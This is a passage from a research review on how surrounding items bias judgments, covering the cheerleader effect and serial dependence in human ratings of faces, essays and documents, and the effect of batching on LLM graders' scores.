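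However, chance errors in the ratings could also produce this negative correlation. If a student usually rates a face at 4 but happens to give it a 3 when it is alone, the next rating will probably be closer to 4, so the face will seem to have gained a point from being in a group. The rating of the face alone is part of both quantities in the correlation, so such errors make the correlation negative even if the group has no effect. Burns and colleagues averaged four ratings per face, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They could have avoided it by comparing the change with the ratings the students had given two weeks earlier.

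In the experiment with blended faces, Carragher and colleagues subtracted the rating of the face shown alone from both measures, so the same kind of error would have pushed the correlation upward, in favour of hierarchical encoding. They still found a correlation close to zero, though averaging over many people had made the errors smaller.

Lei and colleagues found the opposite of Burns and colleagues' pattern. From 500 photographs, they selected 50 of the most attractive faces and 50 of the least attractive, using ratings from a separate group of 60 students. Another 30 people saw each face for half a second, once alone and once among four faces of middling attractiveness. On a 7-point scale, ratings of the attractive faces rose from 4.16 alone to 4.48 in the group, and ratings of the unattractive ones fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Showing the faces in a group widened the gap from 1.05 points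 to 1.66 and had no significant effect on the overall average. Both results match the contrast formula. Selecting the faces with other people's ratings avoids the problem with chance errors.

The choice of neighbouring faces may explain the disagreement. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the attractive neighbours were more attractive than every target, and the unattractive ones were less attractive than any of them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme groups may have hidden any difference in how contrast affects the targets. They expect moderately attractive neighbours to raise the ratings of attractive faces and lower those of unattractive ones, as Lei and colleagues observed.

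Furl (2016) studied choices instead of ratings. People saw two attractive faces and a less attractive third, and picked the most attractive. When the third face was very unattractive, they chose more consistently between the other two. Furl explained this with divisive normalisation, an idea from neuroscience in which the brain's response to each item is divided by the total response to everything in view. In a common form of the model, the response to face i is

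R<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub> / (σ + ΣV)

V<sub>i</sub> is the face's own attractiveness, ΣV is the sum for all the faces present, and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 1 and the two attractive faces have values of 6 and 5. If the third face has a value of 1, the responses to the attractive faces are 0.46 and 0.38, a difference of about 0.08. If the third face has a value of 4, the responses are 0.38 and 0.31, a difference of about 0.06. With the same amount of random noise in both cases, people will confuse the two attractive faces more often when the third face is more attractive.

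As in a contrast effect, the formula gives a lower response to a face when the faces around it are more attractive. But it does not explain the cheerleader effect. Adding any face increases the total, so the response to the face with a value of 6 falls from 0.86 when it is alone to 0.46 or less in a group. To predict higher ratings in groups, the model would need another rule for turning responses into ratings. Burns and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether the unattractive third face makes the better of the other two look more attractive or the worse one look less attractive.

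### Crossing the target with its neighbours

The experiment by Messner and colleagues comes closest to separating the accounts because it varied the attractiveness of the target and the neighbours independently. They chose 12 attractive and 12 unattractive targets from a database of standardised photographs. Each target appeared alone, between two attractive faces, and between two unattractive ones. The neighbours had the same gender and race as the target. When the target and neighbours were all attractive or all unattractive, separate ratings confirmed that the neighbours were nearly as attractive as the target.

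The analysis covered 586 American participants recruited online. Half rated only attractive targets and half only unattractive ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated 12 faces and saw each target only once, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. At least 94 people rated each face in each condition.

The table gives the average ratings and the accounts that correctly predict the direction of each change. As in Messner and colleagues' work, "averaging" (which predicts a gain for every face) and "encoding" (which predicts only a pull toward the group) are separate accounts.

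| Target | Neighbours | Alone | In the group | Change | Accounts that predict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattractive | Unattractive | 39.10 | 45.48 | +6.38 | Change of evaluation mode, averaging |
| Unattractive | Attractive | 39.10 | 36.25 | −2.85 | Contrast, change of evaluation mode |
| Attractive | Unattractive | 58.44 | 62.06 | +3.62 | Contrast, change of evaluation mode, averaging |
| Attractive | Attractive | 58.44 | 58.85 | +0.41 (not significant) | Contrast, encoding |

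Hierarchical encoding makes the wrong prediction when the target and its neighbours differ in attractiveness, because the ratings moved away from the neighbours' level in both cases. Its only correct prediction is that ratings of attractive faces don't change among equally attractive ones, which contrast also predicts. The social account predicts higher ratings in every row, so it cannot explain the drop in the second row.

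The largest change was for an unattractive face shown between two equally unattractive faces, whose rating rose by more than 6 points. Contrast does not predict this rise, because the face barely differs from its neighbors in attractiveness. A change of evaluation mode explains it if the face falls short of the viewers' internal standard.

Attractive faces no longer exceed the standard when they are shown with equally attractive ones, so the same account should also predict lower ratings for them, but their ratings did not fall. The account could still be right if the internal standard was close to the attractive faces' own level, because changing the standard would then make little difference.

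The two formulas can be compared roughly using these numbers. If the neighbours alone set the standard in a group, a change of evaluation mode should shift both kinds of target by the same amount. With an internal standard of about 54 and a strength of 0.3, its formula predicts a gain of 5.0 points beside unattractive neighbours and a loss of 1.2 beside attractive ones, which is off by about 1.5 points in each row. The contrast formula, with a strength of 0.16, is accurate to within half a point in three rows but off by about 6 points in the first. A change of evaluation mode therefore fits better overall, but its formula has two adjustable numbers instead of one, and there are only four changes to fit.

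Small differences between supposedly equal faces might have caused some contrast in the first row. Messner and colleagues checked whether the unattractive targets that were slightly better than their neighbours gained more. The correlation was only 0.20 and not significant. When the target and neighbours differed by design, the size of the difference correlated strongly with the size of the change (0.86 for attractive targets and 0.66 for unattractive ones). Each correlation is based on 12 faces, so the check is suggestive at best.

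Averaging could also still explain the first row. Unattractive faces tend to have more irregular features, so blending would improve them more than it would improve attractive faces. Averaging and contrast together might explain the whole table. The experiment did not measure which standard people used, and Messner and colleagues say they did not aim to rule out the other processes.

### Failed replications

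*Two Replications of "Hierarchical Encoding Makes Individuals in a Group Seem More Attractive"*, by Ojiro, Gobara and colleagues, repeated Walker and Vul's experiment on group size twice with Japanese participants. At least one attempt gave a pattern similar to the original, but the effect was small and not significant. Burns and colleagues list three other studies that failed to find a gain in attractiveness and consider several possible causes, none of which explains all the failures. The faces in a group may have been too similar, the participants may have been able to see one another, or the faces may have belonged to an unfamiliar ethnic group.

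Contrast is another possible reason, since a study that happens to use attractive neighbours could find no gain, or even a loss, although the neighbouring faces affected every rating. A simpler possible reason is small samples. Carragher and colleagues calculated that, with a d of 0.60, an experiment needs 27 people for an 85 percent chance of detecting the effect, so about one in seven experiments of that size would miss it.

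The failures do not make the effect doubtful. Kramer, Javorková and Jones (2024), in *No influence of face familiarity on the cheerleader effect*, found gains of 2.54 and 2.10 points out of 100 in two online experiments with about 70 people each. The targets were 50 female celebrities, each shown with three women the participants were unlikely to know.

Kramer and colleagues expected being seen in a group to raise attractiveness ratings less for a familiar celebrity, because people already have an opinion of how attractive she is. Hierarchical encoding also predicts a smaller gain for familiar faces, if people remember them with more certainty and so rely less on the group. In both experiments, the estimated influence of familiarity on the gain was zero, which Kramer and colleagues call compelling evidence that familiarity has little or no influence.

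The data don't rule out a large influence of familiarity. In the first experiment, the 95 percent interval includes changes in the gain of up to 0.03 points per point of familiarity. Familiarity ran from 0 to 100, so the gain could differ by as much as 3 points between a completely unknown woman and a very famous one, which is more than the cheerleader effect itself.

### Ratings from memory and ratings in view

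In most of these experiments, the faces disappear before people rate them. Hierarchical encoding is usually described as a bias in memory, so the effect should weaken or vanish if the faces stay on the screen. Hsieh, Gwinn and colleagues (2021), in *The "cheerleader effect" in facial and bodily attractiveness*, tested this with pictures of faces and bodies. Some participants rated the pictures after they had disappeared, and others rated them while they were still visible. Only the ratings from memory showed a significant cheerleader effect, which was larger for bodies than for faces. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the effect arises in memory, not perception.

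Messner and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because their participants rated every face while it was in view. Attractive targets gained an average of 2.0 points across both kinds of neighbour and unattractive ones 1.8, about as much as faces usually gain when people rate them from memory. *The Cheerleader Effect* (Smith, Krenzer and colleagues, 2020), a poster on five experiments, also reports a significant effect with the memory component removed from the task.

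Some of the disagreement may come from looking only at averages. Burns and colleagues argue that some faces can be rated higher in a group and others lower while the average stays the same, so finding no average effect does not prove that the group had no influence. One condition can also reach significance while another falls just short, even when the true effects are similar. Comparing the gains in the two conditions directly would give stronger evidence than testing each one separately.

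Even if the average gain depends on memory, that would not show that memory pulls a face toward its group. Participants in the experiments by Burns and colleagues and by Lei and colleagues also gave their ratings after the faces had disappeared. Those ratings shifted away from the level of the accompanying faces, so contrast does not require the faces to be in view.

### What the face experiments establish about averaging

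Walker and Vul's explanation requires people to average the group, find that average attractive, and remember each face as closer to it. The evidence for the averaging step is good. Carragher and colleagues describe an experiment by Neumann and colleagues in which people saw four faces and then judged whether a single face had been among them. The participants often "recognised" a digital blend of the four, which they had never seen, but not a blend of four other faces.

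Ying and colleagues also found that looking at a group of unattractive faces made the next face seem more attractive. A single face blended from the group had an equivalent effect, which suggests that the visual system had averaged the group.

The second step is less certain. People find digital blends attractive, but the averages they form in their heads may be different. Luo and Zhou, whose work Carragher and colleagues discuss, found that people slightly underestimate the average attractiveness of a group. People should have overestimated the group's attractiveness if they had formed an especially attractive average face. Van Osch and colleagues found that people do overestimate a group's attractiveness, but also that they spend more time looking at its most attractive members, which would raise the estimate without any blending of features.

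For the third step, the results depend on what people judge. Griffiths and colleagues found that people remember a face's expression as closer to the average expression of its group, much as Brady and Alvarez found for the sizes of circles. Some early experiments found a similar effect for attractiveness, including Geiselman and colleagues (1984), who reported that an attractive group raised the rating of a face and an unattractive group lowered it. Lei and colleagues also cite early research in which viewers judged two people as closer in attractiveness when they took them for friends, and as further apart when they seemed unrelated. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on how people group the faces, as it depended on colour for the circles.

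More recent experiments that varied the attractiveness of the surrounding faces mostly found that a target's rating moved away from theirs. Ying and colleagues' results show that this is compatible with averaging, because people can form an average of a group and then judge one of its members against it. A higher rating in a group is therefore not evidence that people blended the face with its neighbours. Better evidence for blending is that a target is rated higher among different faces than among copies of itself, by about one point in a hundred on Carragher and colleagues' estimate.

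## Experiments on people who judge items one after another

In most experiments on groups of faces, people looked at several faces and rated one. An LLM grader scores every item in its batch, with its earlier scores still in the context. A teacher grading a pile of exams does something similar, so judging items one after another may be a closer human match for batched grading than judging a group seen at a glance.

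Psychologists use the term serial dependence when a judgment depends on the items or verdicts just before it. The judge may compare the new item with the last one, or may base the new score partly on the last score. These influences can push the new score in opposite directions, which makes serial dependence hard to measure.

### Faces in succession and faces in pairs

Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987), in *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, studied both arrangements. In their first experiment, people rated photographs of faces one at a time, in series that varied in their range of attractiveness and in how often attractive faces appeared. The same face got higher ratings when less attractive faces were more common, which is a contrast effect. The results fitted range-frequency theory, in which a rating depends on both the item's position within the range and its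 rank among the items.

In the second experiment, the faces came in pairs. A face now got a lower rating when its partner was less attractive, which is assimilation. Ratings still moved away from the level of the other pairs in the series, so the same people showed contrast and assimilation in one session.

In the best-fitting model, people first judge each face against the whole series, as range-frequency theory describes, and then blend the two judgments within a pair. Suppose that, in a series of mostly unattractive faces, one face gets a 6 at the first step and its partner gets a 1. If each rating then moves a fifth of the way toward the other, they become 5 and 2. In a more attractive series, the same faces might get 4 and 0 at the first step and end up at 3.2 and 0.8.

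The assimilation within pairs conflicts with the more recent group experiments, in which ratings mostly moved away from the neighbours' level. The reason is unclear, though two faces may be easier to see as a unit than a marked face among several others. It is also unclear whether a list of essays is more like a pair or a series of faces, because the essays appear together in one prompt but the model reads and scores them in order.

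The rating scale may also affect contrast. In their second experiment, Wedell and colleagues found more contrast between pairs on a 5-point scale than on a 101-point scale. In their first, however, adding categories raised the ratings without reducing the contrast, so a finer scale does not always help.

### The last face and the last rating

When people rate a series of faces, an attractive face usually gets a high rating. If the next rating is also high, the cause could be either the previous face or the rating it received. Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*, separated the two by changing the question from one face to the next. People rated the first face for attractiveness, the second for the darkness of its hair, and so on.

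In a preliminary experiment, hair darkness was unrelated to attractiveness, so a person's rating of the last face's hair darkness contained almost no information about how attractive that face was. A different group had rated all the faces on both traits, which gave each face a baseline value.

Participants' attractiveness ratings shifted toward the hair rating they had just given and away from the baseline attractiveness of the face they had just seen. Pegors told Penn Today, in *Penn study sees changing faces of beauty* (2015), that responses move "towards the previous number but away from what they just saw".

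The push away from the last face was stronger when that face had stayed on the screen longer, but the pull toward the last rating was not. Perceptual after-effects also grow with exposure, so Pegors and colleagues suggest that the push comes from perception. If so, people see a face as more attractive after an unattractive one. A language model reading essays has no visual system that adapts in this way, so this push would be weak evidence that its scores will show contrast.

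When people alternated between rating faces and rating the temperature of places, Pegors and colleagues found no serial effects. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) alternated faces with ringtones and found that the push disappeared but the pull remained. Both results indicate that the push requires similar items, but they conflict on whether the pull does.

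Huang and colleagues also ran the ordinary version of the task, in which people rate every face for attractiveness. Twenty-five students rated 80 men's faces twice each, on a scale from 1 to 8. The analysis used a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

J = a + bT + pJ<sub>prev</sub> + qT<sub>prev</sub>

J is the current rating and T is the baseline attractiveness of the current face. J<sub>prev</sub> and T<sub>prev</sub> are the same quantities for the previous face, and a is a constant. A positive p means the current rating shifts toward the previous rating, and a negative q means it shifts away from the previous face's baseline attractiveness.

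On average, b was 1.09, p was 0.21 and q was −0.23. An extra point on the last rating was associated with a next rating 0.21 points higher, and an extra point of baseline attractiveness in the last face with a next rating 0.23 points lower. The pull (p) was positive for 24 of the 25 students, and the push (q) was negative for all 25.

### Why the two influences are hard to separate

Suppose a teacher gives every good essay an 8 and every poor one a 3, and the essay marked next averages 5 in both cases. The previous essay and its mark may have no effect on the next mark. Or they may have opposite effects that cancel out, with each extra point on the previous mark adding 0.2 to the next one and each extra point of quality in the previous essay subtracting 0.2. The teacher's records fit both explanations equally well because marks and quality always rise and fall together. They could distinguish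 the two explanations only if they included a good essay with a low mark or a poor one with a high mark.

Real ratings are less tidy, but Kramer and Jones (2020) argue in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models* that the same problem undermines the regression. In each of their five experiments, between 35 and 41 students rated the same 100 women's faces from 0 to 9. The previous face's baseline attractiveness correlated with the student's rating of it at 0.57 to 0.59.

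They therefore ran the analysis with both factors together and then with each separately. The table shows how much the current rating changes for each extra point.

| What was on the screen | Last rating (both factors) | Last face (both factors) | Last face (on its own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current face only | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Last and current faces | 0.24 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
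| Last, current and next faces | 0.16 | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| All 100 faces | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Current face only, with a circular scale | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.05 (not significant) |

The last face seems to push the next rating away when the analysis includes both factors. When the last face is the only factor, it has no clear effect or pulls the next rating slightly closer. Kramer and Jones got the same result when they reanalysed the data from Huang and colleagues' first experiment. They conclude that the estimates with both factors can't be interpreted, and that the push may be a statistical artefact.

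But the change of sign does not establish that. An attractive face also gets a high rating, which pulls up the next rating. In the first experiment, an extra point of attractiveness raised a face's own rating by 0.87 points. The pull raises the next rating by 0.23 of that, or 0.20 points, and the push lowers it by 0.14. The net effect should be about 0.06, close to the 0.03 that the simpler analysis found. In all five experiments, the same calculation comes within about 0.03 of the simpler estimate. A real push and a real pull that mostly cancel would therefore produce all the results in the table. Kramer and Jones point out that the previous face can affect the next rating directly or through its own rating, but they count both routes as the effect of the face.

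A more serious problem is that people may rate generously for a while and then strictly for a while. A student in a generous spell might give a 6 to a face that others rate 5, then also overrate the next face by a point. The first rating did not cause the second, but the regression will show a pull toward it. The regression will also show a push away from the previous face's baseline. If two faces both got a 6, the rating suggests generosity for the face with a baseline of 5 but not for the one with a baseline of 6, so the less attractive face predicts a higher next rating.

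If drifting generosity were the only cause, q would equal −p × b. In Huang and colleagues' data, that would be −0.21 × 1.09, or −0.23, which matches the q they found. Drift alone could account for both of their coefficients.

Drift cannot easily explain the push that Pegors and colleagues found. A generous spell might raise both a hair rating and the attractiveness rating after it, which would look like a pull. But the hair rating does not depend on how attractive the face is, so drift would not create a false push. Drift would also produce no net effect of the last face, but Kramer and Jones found a small positive effect in the three experiments where that face stayed on the screen. They caution that this effect is less certain than the pull of the last rating, because the first two experiments did not differ significantly.

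The next face had no measurable influence even when people could see it, with estimated effects of −0.01 in one experiment and 0.01 in the other. A face seems to affect the judgment of another only after people have judged it, or at least considered it. If the same holds for an LLM grader, earlier items in a list would influence its grades more than later ones, even though the model has read them all.

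### Removing the rating or the face

Removing one of the influences separates them more cleanly. Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, gave 62 people two tasks. In one, people looked at a face for three seconds without rating it, then rated a second face. In the other, they clicked a number from 0 to 9 that the computer had chosen at random, then rated a face.

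Each additional point of attractiveness in the unrated face lowered the next face's rating by 0.14 points. The faces appeared in random order and people did not rate the first one, so neither a previous score nor a period of generous rating can explain the effect. This is the best evidence here that the previous item itself can cause contrast. Kramer and Pustelnik acknowledge that people may still have judged the first face silently.

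The random number had almost no effect on ratings. Each extra point in the number went with a rating 0.02 points higher, which narrowly missed significance. At that rate, someone who had just clicked on 9 would rate a face less than 0.2 points higher than someone who had clicked on 0. In the ordinary task, the estimated effect of the previous rating was about ten times as large.

Drift may explain part of that stronger pull, since a random number does not drift along with a person's ratings. Kramer and Pustelnik suggest that the pull may require people to choose the number themselves, or to have a face in front of them when they choose it. If choosing matters, a score that a user pastes into a prompt may affect an LLM grader less than a score the model has produced, although both are only text in its context.

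The pull does not come mainly from repeating the same hand movement. In the last of Kramer and Jones's experiments, the options formed a circle around the face and the mouse pointer returned to the centre each time, yet the pull was as strong as before. Huang and colleagues found that the pull was weaker but still present when people spoke their ratings aloud. They think people use the last rating as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. When the researchers told people the baseline value of each face after they had rated it, the pull weakened and the push disappeared.

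Other experiments in which people did not rate the previous item found assimilation. Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, had people look at one image without responding and then rate another. According to Kramer and Pustelnik, people liked the second image more when the first was more appealing. The images were artistic photographs, mostly of scenery.

Exposure time may explain part of the disagreement. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) showed 16 people a rapid sequence of 300 faces and asked them to judge each one attractive or unattractive. People were more likely to find a face attractive after an attractive one, and the face before that had a weaker effect in the same direction. Experiments with exposures of up to a second have tended to find assimilation toward the previous face, and those with exposures of three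 seconds or more, contrast. But Chang and colleagues also showed their photographs for three seconds, so timing is not the whole explanation.

### Relevance assessors

People who judge documents for search engines do work much closer to LLM grading. An assessor reads a document, decides how relevant it is to a query, and goes on to the next. Scholer and colleagues tested whether the first documents change the standard for later ones. Eighty-two people began with documents of high, medium or low relevance, then all judged the same set of documents of mixed relevance.

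People who began with poor documents tended to give higher scores to the later ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) calls this threshold priming and tests for it in LLMs. The experimenters controlled the opening documents and kept the later ones the same, so the opening caused the difference, either through the documents themselves or through the low scores they received. A pull toward those low scores would have lowered the later scores, so any such pull must have been weaker than the contrast effect that raised them.

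The surrounding documents also affect whether people judge a document relevant. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people assess the same documents mixed with different sets of other documents. When a method that looks for relevant documents had chosen the others, people judged 42 percent of the shared documents relevant. When the others were a random selection or documents that a classifier was unsure about, people judged 54 percent of the shared documents relevant. Roegiest and Cormack note that Smucker and Jethani (2010) had found an effect in the same direction with lists that contained many or few relevant documents.

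A difference of 12 percentage points is large enough to matter to anyone who uses the labels. It also shows that contrast occurs with documents as well as pictures, so visual adaptation cannot be its only cause. A change in the judges' standard would explain the effect, as would a tendency to say yes to a roughly constant share of documents. Both explanations could also apply to an LLM grader, since neither depends on vision.

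Carterette and Soboroff found the opposite pattern in assessors' labels, with documents judged in succession tending to get the same label. They had no separate judgments of the same documents for comparison, so they could not tell whether one label influenced the next. Similar documents may have been judged close together, or the assessors' standards may have drifted.

### Essay markers, judges and umpires

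Essay marking is the closest human counterpart to the LLM task, and the evidence there points to assimilation. Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that an essay's score moved toward the score before it. Their statistical model allows for differences among both the markers and the items, as does the one Kramer and Jones later used for faces. Attali (2011) found that the similarity between successive essay scores fell as the time between them grew.

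Both results could arise if markers use the last score as an anchor. They could also arise if a marker's generosity drifts, because scores given close together would then be the most alike. Randomizing the essay order prevents good essays from clustering, but the marker's generosity can still drift.

Some professional decisions alternate instead. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges in the United States were less likely to grant asylum just after granting it to someone else, loan officers were less likely to approve an application just after approving one, and baseball umpires were less likely to call a strike just after calling one.

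Drift in generosity would make successive decisions more alike, so it cannot have produced this alternation and may have hidden some of it. The umpires provide the strongest evidence that the effect is an error. Cameras record where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Asylum cases have no such record of the right answer, so the argument there depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits.

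Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. This is the belief that a streak is unlikely to continue even when each case is independent, so someone who has just said yes twice may expect the next case to deserve a no. On this account, the earlier verdicts cause the contrast. But a weak application may also look worse after a strong one, and the researchers could not completely rule out contrast between the cases themselves.

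## LLM studies that score the same items alone and together

The face experiments compare ratings of the same face alone and in a group. Some LLM studies similarly have a model score an item in its own prompt and again in a prompt with other items. If being in a group were enough to raise an item's score, as it seems to be for faces, batched scores would be higher on average. If the model moved each score toward the batch average, the scores would be closer together. The other items might also help the model use the scale, which would spread the scores out and could make them more accurate.

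Because few of these studies compare strong neighbours with weak ones, they are mainly evidence about the level, spread and accuracy of batched scores.

### Ratings of wins and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In one condition, the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt. In another, they rated the outcomes one at a time with their earlier answers in view. In the last, they rated all 40 outcomes in a single numbered list. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, completed every condition, with 30 runs of each.

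Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount<sup>ρ</sup>

β is the strength of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ determines how fast ratings grow with the amount. If ρ is 1, £2 gets twice the rating of £1. If ρ is 0.2, £2 gets only about 15 percent more. The exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20 when the models rated outcomes alone, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 with all the outcomes together.

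For gains, the fitted curves imply these ratings:

| Model | Condition | Winning £1 | Winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier ratings in view | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier ratings in view | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 2 | 18 |

When Kimi K2.5 rated outcomes alone, it put a £12 win only 12 points above a £1 win. When all the outcomes were in one list, the gap was 45 points, and the largest win reached the top of the scale. GPT-5 nano's ratings also became nearly proportional to the amounts when the outcomes were listed together, but its gap grew only from 13 points to 17, and it left the upper part of the scale unused. In some runs it may have repeated the amount as its rating, giving 12 for £12. Marks and Vollberg's quality checks include one for this kind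 of repetition, and GPT-5 nano's list ratings were the only condition where the checks flagged more than a negligible number of ratings.

By the same curves, the average rating of the 20 gains fell from about 22 alone to 16 in the list for Kimi K2.5, and from about 31 to 6 for GPT-5 nano. When items were rated alone, both models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss, but in the list this difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5.

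The ratings fit the range part of range-frequency theory, but rank seems to have had little influence. Half of the gains were £2 or less, so a £2 gain ranked above 29 of the 40 outcomes but was only 58 percent of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Its rating should be about 16 if range and rank counted equally, and about 8 if only range counted. Kimi K2.5's curve gives 9.

The answer format also changed in this comparison, from a single number to a list of 40, and a model writing a long list might space out its numbers whatever the items were. The condition with earlier ratings in view kept the one-at-a-time format, and the exponents still rose, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the rise was smaller and uneven, with some runs almost linear and others close to a single step, and having its own past answers in the prompt could also have influenced the model. A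 second version of the task, about stock prices, gave the same order of exponents (0.26 to 0.43, then 0.52 to 0.68, then 0.98 to 0.99), though with the same two models.

These results may not carry over to grading. The prompt states the amount of each win, so a model can use arithmetic to make its ratings proportional, but an essay comes with no such number. There is also no correct rating to compare with. People's feelings about money do not rise in proportion to the amount, so ratings are not more accurate just because they fall closer to a straight line.

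### Texts graded in mixed batches

Yuan and colleagues compared scores from their BatchEval method with human ratings, so their study offers evidence on accuracy. For each batch of ten texts, GPT-4 wrote an analysis of every text and then gave each a decimal score. After each round, the researchers used the scores to form new batches that mixed good, middling and poor texts.

On a set of chatbot replies, the final scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings. The best single-item method reached 0.70 with scored examples in its prompt and 0.68 without them. Across four tasks, the average improvement over the best earlier methods was 0.065.

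The batched scores were also spread more evenly over the scale. Yuan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when every score is equally common. Entropy was 3.02 for single-item grading, 3.15 for batched grading and 2.76 for the human raters. So although the batched scores agreed better with people about which texts were good, their overall distribution was less like the human one. An even spread is not valuable in itself, since a grader could produce one by assigning scores at random.

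Allowing decimal scores accounts for little of the improvement. When GPT-4 had to give whole numbers, the correlation was still 0.74. Asking it to rank the texts before scoring them lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.73. Yuan and colleagues suspect the model then relied on the ranking and neglected the texts.

The mix of texts in a batch mattered more. Random batches gave a correlation of 0.73, but batches of texts with similar scores gave 0.67, slightly worse than grading each text alone. A change in the grading standard between batches would explain this, because the same score would then mean different things.

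Yuan and colleagues found some support for this in what they call batch bias. They compared the average score of a batch with the average the same texts received over all rounds. The difference was largest for batches of similar texts and smallest for mixed ones. A change of evaluation mode and range-frequency theory both predict this, but hierarchical encoding and simple contrast do not, because they leave the average of a batch unchanged. However, the measure does not include the direction of the difference, so it does not show that strong batches lost points and weak ones gained them.

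BatchEval differs from the single-item methods in several ways, including the prompt and the number of scores per text. Yuan and colleagues made a better comparison by running their own method on 125 dialogues in batches of 1, 2, 5 and 10. As the batches grew, agreement with people generally rose at first, then fell. This happened even with a single round of scores, so scoring a few texts together helped even without averaging. Llama-2-13b, a small model of the time, benefited only from batches of two or three. These models date from 2023, and current ones can probably handle larger batches.

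The averaging helps for a separate reason, which follows from an identity about squared errors:

error of the average = average error of the single scores − variance of the single scores

Suppose people rate a text 2. If a grader gives it 2.5 every time, the squared error is 0.25, and averaging its scores doesn't reduce the error. If a grader gives 1.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half, each score has the same squared error, but the scores average to 2. New neighbours in each round make a text's scores vary, so the errors caused by the neighbours can partly cancel when the scores are averaged. On the chatbot replies, BatchEval's individual scores had smaller errors and more variance than those from the single-item method.

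### Passages judged for relevance

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested batching on passages retrieved by a search system. A model scored each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer). Each prompt contained either one passage or a batch of 10, 30 or 90. The model scored each passage between 1 and 15 times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

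The table shows their results for legal searches with 30 passages each. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages score above irrelevant ones and has a maximum of 100. Each cell gives the result with one score per passage, then with the average of 15 scores.

| Passages per prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
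| 1 | 32 → 41 | 24 → 28 | 24 → 29 |
| 10, in the same batches and order each time | 31 → 44 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 33 |
| 10, in new batches each time | 31 → 46 | 22 → 38 | 25 → 39 |
| 30, in a new order each time | 30 → 45 | 20 → 32 | 24 → 38 |

With one score per passage, batching made little difference for GPT-4o and Nova Pro and was slightly harmful for Sonnet. The harm was larger on a collection of passages about Covid, where Sonnet's result fell from 68 to 58 when all 30 passages were in one prompt in random order. Batching clearly helped only when scores were averaged.

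For Sonnet, that advantage came entirely from changing the batches. Fifteen scores from identical batches were no better than fifteen scores of each passage alone (27 against 28), but changing the batch each time raised the result to 38. GPT-4o gained a little even from identical batches. Korikov and colleagues suggest that writing a series of scores may produce more varied results than writing one.

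Some of the improvement may come from a finer scale. With only four possible scores, many of the 30 passages must tie. A passage that gets a 2 every time the model reads it alone still averages 2 after 15 attempts. If it gets a 2 in some batches and a 3 in others, it might average 2.4, which separates it from a passage that usually gets a 2. In that case, the neighbours would help mainly by making each passage's score vary.

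Batching also lowered some models' scores. In batches of 30, Sonnet's and Nova Pro's average scores were usually far lower than those they gave passages alone, except at the very front of the batch. GPT-4o's averages stayed close. These batches kept the search system's order, in which the most relevant passages should come first, so the pattern may partly reflect that order. An equal drop in every score would not change the precision–recall measure, but it would leave fewer passages for someone who keeps only those scoring at least 2.

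Very large batches made it harder to tell good passages from bad. In legal searches with 90 passages, GPT-4o's result was 20 when it scored each passage once on its own, and 14 when it scored them all once in a single shuffled prompt. With 15 scores per passage, both methods reached 29, while batches of 30, redrawn each time, reached 36. Toward the end of the 90-passage batches, relevant and irrelevant passages received almost the same scores.

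This is the most obvious compression in these studies. Hierarchical encoding could explain it if the model was less certain about the later passages and so relied more on the average. But a model that could no longer tell the passages apart and gave them all similar scores would produce the same pattern without forming an average. Smaller batches, in which models could still tell the passages apart, did not show the same loss.

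Batching still has a strong practical advantage in speed. Scoring 30 passages took 2 to 6 seconds in one prompt and 34 to 58 seconds in 30 consecutive prompts. With only a few models running in parallel, a user could average several batched scores for each passage in less time than scoring each passage alone once.

### What the neighbours contribute

None of these three studies shows anything like the cheerleader effect. Scores stayed about the same in some cases and fell in others, so the presence of other items alone does not seem to raise an LLM grader's scores. Kimi K2.5 and BatchEval both used the scale more fully when other items were present, so compression is not the general pattern either.

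Better use of the scale is a more plausible benefit, but the evidence that it makes a single score more accurate is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found an improvement from small batches before averaging, and Korikov and colleagues mostly did not. One possible reason is that the rubric in Korikov and colleagues' prompt describes each of the four scores in a sentence, so the model may gain little from seeing other texts. Hsee and colleagues argue that, for people, comparison matters most when they have no other way to tell whether a value is good. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so this explanation is only a guess. Testing it would require grading the same texts alone and in batches, with and without a detailed rubric.

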